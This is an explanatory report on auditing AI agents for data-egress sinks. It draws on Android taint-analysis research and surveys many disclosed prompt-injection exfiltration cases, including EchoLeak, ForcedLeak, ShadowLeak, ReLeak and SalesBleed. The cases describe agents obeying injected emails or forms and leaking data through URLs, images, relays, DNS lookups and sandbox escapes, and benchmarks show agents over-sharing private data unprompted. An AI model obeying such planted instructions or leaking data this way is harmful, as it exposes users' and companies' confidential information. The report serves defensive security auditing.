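# Finding Every Data Egress Sink in an AI Agent's Tool Suite

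## What is an egress sink, and why does a tool list not show them all?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool might search a mailbox, open a web page or run a program. The agent can use what it learned from one tool when it calls the next, so information from the mailbox can go out in the request for the web page. An egress sink is any operation through which data can reach a party outside the trusted boundary, which encloses the people, machines and services that the agent's owner allows to hold the data. A list of the agent's tools does not show every egress sink, because some tools send data out although their descriptions mention only reading, and one common sink is not part of any tool.

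### How an agent calls its tools

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents usually call tools. At each step the model receives the task, the specifications of the available tools and the results of earlier actions, then writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call. A specification consists of the tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts. A tool call is structured text that picks one tool and fills in its arguments. The model only writes this text. The host application, which runs the model and displays its replies, passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the model's context. The context is all the text the model works from when it writes its next step: the user's request, the emails and web pages the agent has opened, and the model's own notes, all in one sequence.

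Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to any host that connects. An example accompanying the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls the tool `search` with one argument, `q`, set to "otters". Under MCP, the host keeps the full conversation history, so a server receives information about the conversation mainly through these arguments. An agent's tool suite consists of all the functions it can call and the servers and libraries behind them.

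For example, an office assistant might have seven tools and show its replies in a chat window that renders Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images.

| Tool | Arguments | Description |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | message | Opens a message in the user's mailbox |
| `search_files` | query | Searches the company's documents |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | Sends a message |
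| `fetch_url` | address | Reads a web page |
| `web_search` | query | Searches the web |
| `create_event` | title, time, attendees, notes | Adds an event to the calendar |
| `run_python` | code | Runs a short program |

Suppose the trusted boundary encloses the company's staff, its own mail, file and calendar servers, and the model provider, and everybody else is outside. On a first pass, an auditor scans the right-hand column for anything that sends and marks `send_email` as the only sink.

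### What counts as a sink

The word "sink" comes from taint analysis, a family of methods for finding leaks and security holes in software. The analyst names the sources, which are the points where data of interest enters a program. Depending on the study, this data may be private, such as a phone's location, or untrusted, such as text from a stranger. The analysis attaches a label, called the taint, to data from a source, keeps the label on the data as the program copies or transforms it, and raises an alarm when labelled data reaches a sink. It needs a list of sources and sinks before it can start, and its guarantees hold only if that list is complete.

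For years, people wrote such lists without an exact definition of a sink. In *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks* (2014), Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden complained that an earlier, widely used tool described sinks as "data that leaves the system", which was too loose for training their classifier, SuSi. They defined data as a value or a reference to a value, and a resource method as one that reads data from or writes data to a shared resource, such as the network or the file system. An Android sink is a call to a resource method that accepts at least one non-constant value from the app and writes it to the resource. The method `sendTextMessage` qualifies because the text and phone number can both vary and the mobile network is shared. The method `reboot` does not qualify because it accepts only a code from a fixed set of flags, and so carries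 none of the user's data.

Two parts of this definition need adjusting to fit an agent, and the first is the condition about constants. An analyst can read an app's constants in its source code, but an agent's model writes arguments at run time with the whole context available, so nearly every argument is non-constant. The closest equivalent to `reboot` is a tool whose schema limits an argument to a few fixed options, and even a choice among eight options can convey three bits to whoever receives the call. Rasthofer and colleagues knowingly left out some leaks of this sort, such as the phone's vibration state, which another app could in theory observe. These leaks are called implicit flows, in which data influences what a program does, or whether it does it, without being copied.

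The other part is the shared resource. A file that every app on a phone can read is shared in the Android sense. Whether sharing counts as egress, though, depends on who receives the data. A document that the office assistant saves in the company's own file store is shared with colleagues, but it has not left the company.

Writers on agents, by contrast, have mostly widened the term. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts as a sink any tool whose use "may cause a security-relevant effect", and its examples include both `execute_code` and `send_email`. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a sink as "a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context". These definitions suit a defender worried about hostile text taking over an agent's actions, where deleting a folder is as bad as emailing it out, but they are too wide for an egress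 audit. A tool that deletes files and sends nothing outside is dangerous but is not an egress sink. `run_python` is a sink in both the wide sense and the egress sense unless something cuts its programs off from the network, because a program can open a connection.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime that restricts what agents may do, comes closer to the sense needed here by defining a sink as a concrete external destination. Each operation must declare its direction (none, inward, outward or both) and every actual recipient, so that approval of one recipient does not cover the rest. Both rules guard against inferring too much from a tool's name. The owner must still decide who counts as external. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the boundary may be the edge of the company's network or the edge of a single computer, depending on where the server is.

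### A sink is a parameter

`fetch_url` shows why the first audit went wrong. It is accurately described as reading a web page, but to do that, the host has to send the page's address to the server that holds it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that "a URL can carry more than a destination". The part of an address after the question mark can hold any text. If the model appends a line from a confidential document there and requests the page, the site's operator can read that line in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. The same thing happens when software loads an image or a link preview, often in the background without the user seeing it.

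Definitions based on write operations miss some egress sinks. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, limits its entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* to tools "capable of performing write operations". The entry usefully notes that stolen data travels in the tool's input parameters, but its definition leaves out page readers. A page reader changes nothing on the server it contacts, so its author could honestly label it read-only.

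So the sink to mark is the parameter. In `fetch_url`, it is the address, which serves as both destination and payload. In `send_email`, the recipient field determines who gets the message, while the subject and body carry the content. Tools for analysing ordinary code already work at this level. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript*, a manual for its code analyser CodeQL, marks an argument passed to a function that runs commands as the sink, and GitHub's corresponding format for Java has fields for both the method's name and the input. Agent permissions are usually coarser. Dong and colleagues point out that they control whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values may go into each argument or who may receive them.

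Whether a parameter is a sink depends partly on what the host lets the model write there. Anthropic warns that its page-fetching tool poses a risk of data exfiltration when untrusted input meets sensitive data, and it lets its model Claude fetch only URLs that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. Claude then chooses from a list instead of writing free text, which makes the parameter much more like `reboot`. Anthropic says some risk remains, and Willison (2026) reports that someone found a hole in the design.

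The remaining exit, the agent's answer to the user, is not in the table of seven tools. *PACE* (2026), a paper on enforcing limits on agents' tool use, lists this answer as "itself an egress site". Although the user is inside the boundary, the office assistant's answer can send data outside it through the chat window. A Markdown reply can include an image by giving its address, and to show the image the window must request it from whatever server the address names. Willison (2023) describes how an attacker could have a model encode private data in such an address, so that displaying the reply sends the data to that server without any tool call by the agent.

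### What a theft requires

An attacker can use these exits by sending the office assistant an email, without breaking into it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the weakness to how a model takes in text in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request and the attacker's email end up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably judge a passage's authority by its source.

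Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. Suppose an attacker sends an employee an email that tells the assistant to look up the latest salary review and open a particular web page with the figures added to its URL. Each tool works as designed, but `read_email` brings in the untrusted content, `search_files` supplies the private data, and `fetch_url` sends it out.

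Whether the three conditions hold depends on the combination of tools. As the Model Context Protocol post observes, a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous alone. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and a single tool can meet more than one condition. `read_email` reads both private correspondence and messages from strangers, while `fetch_url` can read hostile pages and send data out in the URLs it requests, so these two tools are enough to steal data. All three conditions would still hold if the company acted on the first audit by requiring human approval for every `send_email` call or removing that tool.

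Models now obey injected instructions less often than they used to. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also reproduces a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that used an email disguised as a follow-up on restructuring plans and worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. A defence that depends on refusal has to succeed against every new wording. Willison says vendors who fixed earlier holes of this kind usually did so by locking down the route through which data could leave.

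### Leaks without an attacker

Data also leaves when everyone means well. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asked an agent to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The agent read the file and sent the credit card number and its security code as well. They call this data over-exposure and define it with sets:

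$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

Here $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved from the source of private data, $D_{trans}$ is what it transmitted to the sink, $D_{nec}$ is what the task strictly needed, and $D_{int}$ is what the user intended to share. Data is over-exposed if the agent retrieved and transmitted it, but the task did not strictly need it and the user did not intend to share it. In a test environment derived from 6,675 real tools, Lin and colleagues found over-exposure in 57% of the potential chains of tool calls. That figure counts chains where over-exposure can happen, so it is little guide to how often it happens in everyday use.

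A tool call can send private data that the tool doesn't need, in an argument that nobody would think to check. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The weather service needs only a city but receives the name and street address of a cancer hospital. Across 20 everyday requests, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained private information that the tool did not need. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this only to between 36% and 76%. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which are now old.

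Newer models still leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in which no instruction asked for such information. The share of tasks with at least one leak to a prohibited recipient in a single run ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The benchmark kept only tasks that had already made a test agent leak, so these are not everyday rates, and the differences within the benchmark are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect and 85% of the personal preferences. Common destinations included calendars and shared documents, which an auditor looking for "send" would miss.

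A list of sensitive words would not settle which of these flows are wrong, because the same fact can be appropriate for one tool and not for another. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical symptom, which belongs in a clinical record but not in a payment note, and judges each fact separately for each tool. The nine agents it tested completed their tasks well, but unauthorized disclosure reached 51% of the available opportunities in tickets and 35% in handoffs to other teams. Many such tickets never leave a company, so whether they count as egress again depends on where the boundary is drawn.

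Dong and colleagues tested a case between accident and theft. A memo of doubtful origin, presented as a checklist or an audit requirement, states that a routine call must include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, although the stated policy restricts their use. The agent calls the right tool for the task but includes the restricted data. This happened in 21% to 75% of sessions, depending on the model. The experiment was small, with 120 sessions, invented customers and no real transmission.

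### Scoring the first audit

Precision is the share of reported sinks that are real, and recall is the share of real sinks that are reported. The false-negative rate is one minus recall. The same measures apply to leaks. The first audit of the office assistant reported one sink, `send_email`, which is real, so its precision is 100%. The address in `fetch_url` and the images in the chat window are also sinks, which makes at least three, so recall is at most one third. It could be lower, since nobody has examined the other tools yet. The auditor can't tell this from the audit's output, because an overlooked sink has no entry to check.

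## Which exits have been overlooked in real agents?

Security researchers have found many sinks that the makers of commercial agents overlooked. The researchers usually use indirect prompt injection to make an agent send private data to a server they control, and report the flaw to the vendor before publishing it. In the cases below, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, data left through page readers, chat windows, permitted websites, a code runner and files saved inside the victim's company.

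### Tools described as reading

Atlassian's agent Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for storing documents. The security company PromptArmor found that Rovo's tool for opening web pages accepted any address the agent composed. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo appends the text of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address without asking for approval.

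A reviewer could easily have believed this exit was closed, because administrators can turn off web search for the whole organisation. But that setting doesn't disable the tool that opens search results. A user who returned to the chat later saw only the suggested ticket changes. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, and received thanks and a case number but no further reply. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian did fix a different flaw, which let a single crafted link make Rovo leak company data.

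Anthropic had restricted Claude's page-fetching tool so that the model could not compose addresses freely, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul used this to extract data in July 2026. Paul built a site on which Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing one link after another. The site supplied every address, and the order of Claude's choices conveyed the data, a few bits per choice. An auditor who checked only whether the model could write its own addresses would have passed this design. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, paid no bounty, and stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

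A company that looks for exits by monitoring only its own machines can also miss requests sent from the agent's servers. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that researches questions on the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with invisible instructions made the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. Researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the agent's own servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers.

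### What the chat window loads

Images in replies are the best-known overlooked exit. According to the security company Zenity, independent researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated exfiltration through images against a Bing agent in June 2023. Data can also leave through links if the user clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail, files and chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer rendering links.

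In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to get data out of Copilot without the user clicking anything, and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the email's instructions. The reply contained an image whose address held private data.

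Microsoft had two protections against this. A filter removed outside links from replies, though it missed some. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. Copilot's list had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a site. One of these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted only this service, which then contacted the attacker. A reviewer reading the list would have seen a familiar domain, with no sign that it hosted a relay.

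The researchers reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Ravia says that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so a customer could have found the exit in an audit but could not have closed it.

After the repair, other Microsoft services could still relay data. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, in which a Bing service passed on data from Copilot's enterprise search after the victim clicked a link to a Microsoft site. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which disclosed three attacks on December 3, includes one that also used Bing as a relay. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal,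 2026) describes an attack with the same pattern as EchoLeak, which used an unread email, an image in the reply and a Microsoft service that fetched the image. Microsoft fixed this flaw on November 15.

Host applications can also display a model's output outside the chat. Copilot, for example, can write a web page and show it in a preview pane. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that the pane removed ordinary images but still loaded outside resources by another route. An auditor must therefore examine every part of the interface that displays the model's output, because a safeguard in one part may be missing or weaker in another.

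### Permitted domains that outsiders can use

The Teams relay belonged to Microsoft. In other cases, attackers could receive data directly at a permitted domain.

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their public website, and whatever a visitor submits becomes a sales lead in their records. In ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, the submitted text contained instructions for the agent. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, its reply included an image whose URL contained leads' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but the registration of one of them had expired. Willison recounts that the researchers registered that domain and found the data in their server's log. Reviewing the list would not have revealed the problem, because the list did not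 change when the registration expired.

Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The fix took about six weeks, from July 28 to September 8, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. Itay Ravia, who led the EchoLeak research, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

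An attacker can also use a permitted domain that is properly maintained, because many people have accounts on it. The email application Superhuman let its assistant's replies load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form on that domain can store data sent in an image request, so an attacker's form could collect the contents of dozens of emails. Willison credits Superhuman with prioritizing the report and fixing the flaw.

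Google made a similar mistake in Antigravity, its AI code editor. The editor's browser tool may visit only listed domains, but in November 2025 PromptArmor found that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The site is useful for testing software, but also for receiving stolen data. In PromptArmor's demonstration, instructions on a web page made the agent send code and cloud credentials there. Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix, so it paid no bounties for reports of it. Another researcher reported a problem with images in Antigravity's replies, which Google classed as intended behaviour.

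In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the exit was Anthropic's own API. By default, the agent can reach only a short list of domains, but the list includes the API, which accepts file uploads to any customer's account. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an attacker could supply a key to the attacker's own account and have the agent upload the victim's files there. Reviewers would probably pass over this entry because they expect an Anthropic product to send traffic to Anthropic.

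In all three products, the list specified a domain, but the recipient was a single account or address on it. An egress auditor therefore needs to ask whether a stranger can receive data at that domain, rather than the usual question of whether the site is trustworthy.

### Traffic that nobody requests

In September 2026, Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, an attack that bypassed the control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Like ForcedLeak, it began with the public form, but this time the data left in host-name lookups (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

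Before a computer can contact a server by name, it must look up the server's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), which passes the query on until it reaches a server that answers for that domain. If the first part of the name contains a company's name or the size of a deal, whoever runs that server can read it, even if no web request follows. Lists of an agent's network calls tend to leave out these lookups because ordinary software makes them automatically, without the programmer writing any code to send them. Zenity reported a flaw of this kind in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18.

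Another ReLeak attack sent data out even less directly, through a saved file. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. The researchers made it save a file with a link that contained confidential data, and the data left the organisation when one of Microsoft's background processes later accessed the file. On a list of tools, this exit looks like saving a document to the company's own storage. The agent had finished before the data left, so a record of its tool calls would show only the saved file. Microsoft patched the flaw on November 11, 2026.

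The remaining ReLeak attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in an isolated sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on September 17. A reviewer who relied on the documentation would have left the code interpreter off the list of sinks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) makes the same point for developers, who had a documented block on outbound traffic that failed. Testing such a block from inside the sandbox would be better evidence than its description, though other attempts could still succeed even if the test sent nothing out.

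Researchers from the team that found EchoLeak also found ReLeak, and they concluded that "too little progress has been made". Faisal observes that Copilot's abilities to display images, write files and run code each gave data a new way out when they were added. Even a complete audit of Copilot from early 2025 would therefore have gone out of date.

### Data that someone opens later

Some tools put data where it stays until a person or program opens it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its user without asking for approval. An email can contain external images, which the mail program requests when the user opens the message. Willison reported in May 2026 that an attacker could use this to obtain download links for the user's files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. Some of these links let anyone download the file without a further login. Checking the recipient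 would not have caught this, because the emails went to the user's own address.

A reply to a support ticket can send internal data to an attacker. Researchers at Cato Networks showed this in June 2025 with Atlassian's MCP server, which connects outside agents to Jira and Confluence. An outsider could submit a ticket containing instructions and wait for an employee to have an agent process it. The agent then wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Atlassian accurately described the server's functions as summarising work and creating issues or pages, but whether a reply leaves the company depends on who can see the ticket, and the tool's name and arguments may not reveal that. Simon Willison could not tell whether Atlassian had released a fix. He recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might be able to see.

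### Six classes of exit

The table groups the cases by the operation that took the data out or made it available. The last column applies each class to the office assistant with seven tools and a chat window.

| Exit class | Does a tool's description show it? | Cases | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sending tools | Yes | Copilot Cowork's emails | `send_email`; invitations from `create_event` |
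| Requests made by reading tools | No, it mentions only reading | Rovo, Claude's page fetcher, Antigravity, ShadowLeak | `fetch_url`, `web_search` |
| Rendering by the host application | No, because no tool is involved | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak, Superhuman, ReLeak's images | The chat window |
| Code execution | In part: it mentions running code, but may be silent or wrong about network access | ReLeak's code interpreter | `run_python` |
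| Background traffic | No | SalesBleed's lookups, ReLeak's saved files | Host-name lookups, link scanning, logs and telemetry (usage reports that software sends to its maker) |
| Storage that someone else reads later | In part: it mentions writing, but seldom the readers | Atlassian's MCP server, Claude Cowork's uploads | Event notes that outside guests can read |

Some cases fit more than one class. The data in Copilot Cowork's email stayed in the user's inbox until the mail program rendered the email and loaded its images. Superhuman's data left through rendering and was then stored in the attacker's form. An auditor who needs one entry per exit can record where data crosses the boundary, but should also note the earlier steps, since blocking any of them would have stopped the leak.

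A tool's description fully reveals only the first class. For code execution and storage, the description gives the auditor a reason to investigate further, but for reading tools it does not. Rendering and most background traffic may have no description at all. These exits belong to the host application, the operating system or another company's service, and the people who maintain the tool list may have no control over them.

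MITRE's catalogue covers some of these exits. Its entry on exfiltration through tool invocation is limited to tools that can write, and gives emails, documents, customer records and generated images or videos as examples of carriers. A separate entry, *LLM Response Rendering*, covers private data that leaves when the user's program displays a reply. An auditor working from these two entries would probably check sending tools, writable storage and the chat window, but could overlook page readers and background traffic. In the tool entry, MITRE also says that an attacker who tampers with one tool can use it to change the inputs and destination of another, legitimate one. A review of one tool at a time would miss this, so a parameter that looked safe when its tool was the only one installed may need a second look whenever the owner adds a server.

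### Why the cases give no rates

These disclosures show that each kind of exit exists, but not how common it is, because nobody publishes a count of the agents that researchers examined without finding a leak. Copilot appears repeatedly partly because many companies use it and the same specialists keep studying it. Image rendering appears often partly because researchers have known since 2023 how to look for it. Cato, PromptArmor and Zenity also sell security services, so they benefit from the publicity that a striking attack on a famous product brings.

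The reports leave out exits that vendors find on their own. Anthropic says it already knew of the flaw Paul discovered, which would have remained private if he had not published it. A vendor that classifies a leak as intended behaviour also gives researchers less reason to report the next one.

The cases also don't show how often criminals use these exits. Most are demonstrations by researchers, and neither Microsoft nor Cato knew of real attacks using EchoLeak or ReLeak. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because Rovo's chat history showed no trace of the theft and ShadowLeak's requests could bypass the victim's monitoring entirely.

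No case in the table used a search query, a calendar invitation or telemetry, though all three can carry text to someone outside. Agents in the office tests by Guo and colleagues put protected information into calendars without any attacker telling them to. An auditor who used the disclosures as a checklist would miss these exits.

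## How were sink lists built for Android and the web, and how complete are they?

Researchers who study Android apps and web browsers have built sink lists by going through everything an app can call or a page can load and marking what sends data out. This can find sinks that are missing from a record of past leaks, which contains only those somebody has already found. Android researchers first wrote the lists by hand, then trained classifiers to produce them, and have recently used language models. Browser researchers assembled theirs from test suites and specifications. Both groups have measured, at least in part, how much their lists leave out.

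### How SuSi builds a list

An Android app reaches the network, the file system and the phone's hardware by calling methods, the named operations that the system offers to programs. Android 4.2, released in 2012, had about 110,000 public methods, too many to sort by hand, and each new version would have required sorting again. Rasthofer and colleagues therefore labelled a small sample by hand and built SuSi to learn from it how to label the rest.

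SuSi's training set contained 779 methods, drawn at random from about 12,600 for which an earlier project had recorded the required permissions. In the training set, 22% of methods were labelled as sinks, 13% as sources and 65% as neither, so SuSi had only about 170 examples of a sink.

SuSi describes each method by 144 features, each of which is true, false or undecidable. Many concern the method's name, such as whether it starts with "get" or "put". Others cover whether the method takes parameters, what type of value it returns, or whether its class name contains a word like "Manager". A method that returns nothing is rarely a source, and sinks usually have parameters. Names are among the most informative features because Android's developers tend to follow shared habits and copy parts of one method when writing another.

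With names and other surface features alone, neither precision nor recall rose above about 60%. SuSi therefore also runs a small taint analysis inside each method. It treats the method's parameters as tainted, follows them through assignments, and checks whether any reaches a call to another method whose name starts with a word such as "update". If one does, the method probably passes its caller's data onward, as a sink would. Rasthofer and colleagues first tried a precise analysis that followed data from method to method, but it took too long on so large a system. The coarser analysis makes mistakes, but they matter less because its result is only one of many features.

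SuSi represents each method as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, finds the flat boundary that best separates the labelled sinks from the other labelled methods, then classifies each new method by which side it falls on. SuSi identifies sources the same way. Classifying all of Android 4.2 took 26 minutes on a laptop. SuSi then sorts the sinks into 15 categories, including network, file, log, text message and calendar, so that an analyst can focus on one route out of the phone.

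A few Android methods are both sources and sinks, such as those that exchange data with a device held close to the phone. They were too rare to justify their own class, so SuSi has to label each as one or the other. Such cases are common among an agent's tools. For example, `fetch_url` brings in a page and sends out an address. A classifier that allowed only one label per tool could label it a source and repeat the first audit's mistake.

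### How many sinks SuSi finds

Rasthofer and colleagues tested SuSi by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled methods at random into ten groups and tested SuSi on each group after training it on the other nine. Average precision and recall were about 92%, but recall for sinks alone was between 82% and 86%. The average is weighted by the number of examples in each class, and most examples are neither sources nor sinks. SuSi classifies about 95% of those correctly, so the average mainly reflects its success with methods that an auditor doesn't care about.

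| Test of SuSi | Average recall, all classes | Recall, sinks | Precision, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, with permissions as a feature | 91.9% | 82.2% | 87.2% |
| Cross-validation, without permissions | 92.8% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Cross-validation, with labels copied to inherited methods | 92.3% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Google Cast API, checked by hand | over 98% | 89% (16 of 18) | 100% |
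| Google Mirror API, checked by hand | over 98% | 94% | 100% |

The last two rows come from sets of methods that were new to SuSi. Google Cast shares a phone's screen with a television, and Google Mirror links a phone to Google's smart glasses. Both sets were small enough for people to check every method. The results are encouraging, but Google Cast has only 18 sinks, so one more miss would have lowered its recall to 83%.

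SuSi's cross-validation figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, so if SuSi missed a sink that the researchers had also missed, the result counted as correct. The sample was also random only within the 12,600 methods with recorded permissions, and the remaining 97,000 or so may be harder or easier to classify.

An analyst who relies on SuSi's categories will miss more sinks than one who uses its whole sink list. In cross-validation, the second round assigned 73% of network sinks and 60% of file sinks to the right category. A search of only the network category would miss the other 27% of network sinks, even though SuSi had correctly marked them as sinks.

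### Hand-made lists and permission lists

Earlier lists were much shorter. One research team's rules for Fortify, a commercial analyser, covered about 100 Android sources and 35 sinks. SuSi's list contained all of these and hundreds more. Rasthofer and colleagues then found that a set of about 11,000 Android malware samples used more than 500 methods that SuSi classed as sinks.

The short lists lacked common sinks as well as rare ones. The malware's three most used sinks were sending a text message, writing to the system log and opening a connection to a web address. Rasthofer and colleagues checked three analysis tools, and each lacked at least one of these sinks. Only one tool treated opening a web connection as a sink. The tools recognised seven, six and two of the 15 most used sources.

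They also wrote a small test app that took the phone's approximate location from the nearest mobile mast and saved it in a file that any other app could read. The app wrote the file with a little-known system method that Google leaves out of its standard developer kit. Four analysis tools, two of them commercial, missed the leak. None of the malware used sinks this obscure, though Rasthofer and colleagues expected that to change as tools got better at catching the obvious ones.

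Comparisons like these can prove that a list is incomplete, but not that the longer list is complete. The count of 500 sinks in malware also depends on SuSi's own labels, some of which are wrong.

Some researchers tried to avoid writing a list. Android requires an app to hold a permission before it can perform certain sensitive operations, so the tool LeakMiner took its sources and sinks from a map of the methods that need one. The map includes many methods that run during a permission check but neither read nor send anything of interest. It also misses methods that handle private data without needing a permission, such as the one that returns the name of the user's mobile network, a name that some malware sent to its makers' servers.

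A more serious gap for an egress audit is that the permission maps omit permissions Android enforces in native code (the lower-level code beneath its Java layer), including the permission to use the internet. Permissions also added little to the other information SuSi used, since its recall for sinks was slightly higher without them. An auditor of an agent might similarly start from the tools that require a user's approval, but that list would have omitted the route by which Rovo's data left, because Rovo opened web addresses without asking for approval.

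### The chance of missing none

A recall of 85% sounds high, but an auditor wants to know whether any exit remains open. Suppose an agent's tool suite has 20 sinks, and a method finds each of them independently with probability 0.85. The expected number of misses and the chance of no misses are

$$20 \times 0.15 = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85^{20} \approx 0.039.$$

On average the audit misses three sinks, and it finds all 20 only about 4% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, it would need to find each sink with probability $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 99.7%.

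The average of three missed sinks doesn't depend on the misses being independent, but the 4% chance of missing none does. The misses are probably not independent, because SuSi learns from shared naming and coding habits and so will tend to find or miss similar sinks together. If all 20 sinks were so alike that the method found either all of them or none, it would have an 85% chance of missing none and a 15% chance of missing all 20. Real tool suites fall somewhere between these two cases. In the office assistant, the descriptions of `fetch_url` and `web_search` mention only reading, so a method that depends on descriptions would probably miss both.

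The 85% is an average over many kinds of sink. The tool presumably finds ordinary sinks more often than unusual ones, so it could miss more than three in a suite with many unusual sinks. An attacker who knows the tool can also look for sinks it misses, such as the obscure file method used in the test app.

### How the lists aged

By Android 11, released in 2020, apps could call more than 210,000 methods, and Google's public documentation covered only about 34,000 of them. *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation* (Samhi, Kober and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to improve on SuSi with a neural network called CoDoC, which used each method's whole source code and documentation instead of 144 features. The researchers labelled 1,015 methods, 130 of them sinks, and ran the same kind of cross-validation. CoDoC reached 87% recall and 93% precision for sinks. SuSi, retrained on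 the same labels, reached 71% recall and 86% precision, so SuSi's recall had depended a good deal on which methods people chose to label and how they defined a sink.

CoDoC's advantage did not hold outside the labelled set. Samhi and colleagues ran it on the Android framework and checked 100 of the methods it marked as sinks and 100 it marked as sources. They found that 56 of the sinks and 90 of the sources were wrong. One of the two tools had classed a method that only rounds a number as a sink. The researchers concluded that a classifier can score well in the laboratory on an abstract concept such as privacy and still fail in practice.

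For sinks, rarity can account for most of the drop. In the labelled set, 13% of methods were sinks, and CoDoC's scores imply that it wrongly marked about 1% of the others. CoDoC then classified about 46,000 framework methods that had both code and documentation, and marked 1,061 as sinks. If 56% of those were wrong, it wrongly marked about 600 methods, or 1.3% of those that were not sinks. So CoDoC may have been nearly as accurate on the framework as on the labelled set, yet more than half its list was wrong because real sinks were so scarce. The same calculation does not explain the drop for sources, where the error rate rose several times over. An agent has far fewer tools, and a much larger share of them send data out, so false alarms should be less of a burden.

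These checks give little information about missed sinks, because Samhi and colleagues examined methods that the tools had marked as sources or sinks and did not sample those marked as neither. Comparing the tools' lists gives indirect evidence. CoDoC's list and the retrained SuSi's list each had about 1,000 sinks but very few in common. If both had contained most of the real sinks, they would have shared several hundred, so at least one probably missed many.

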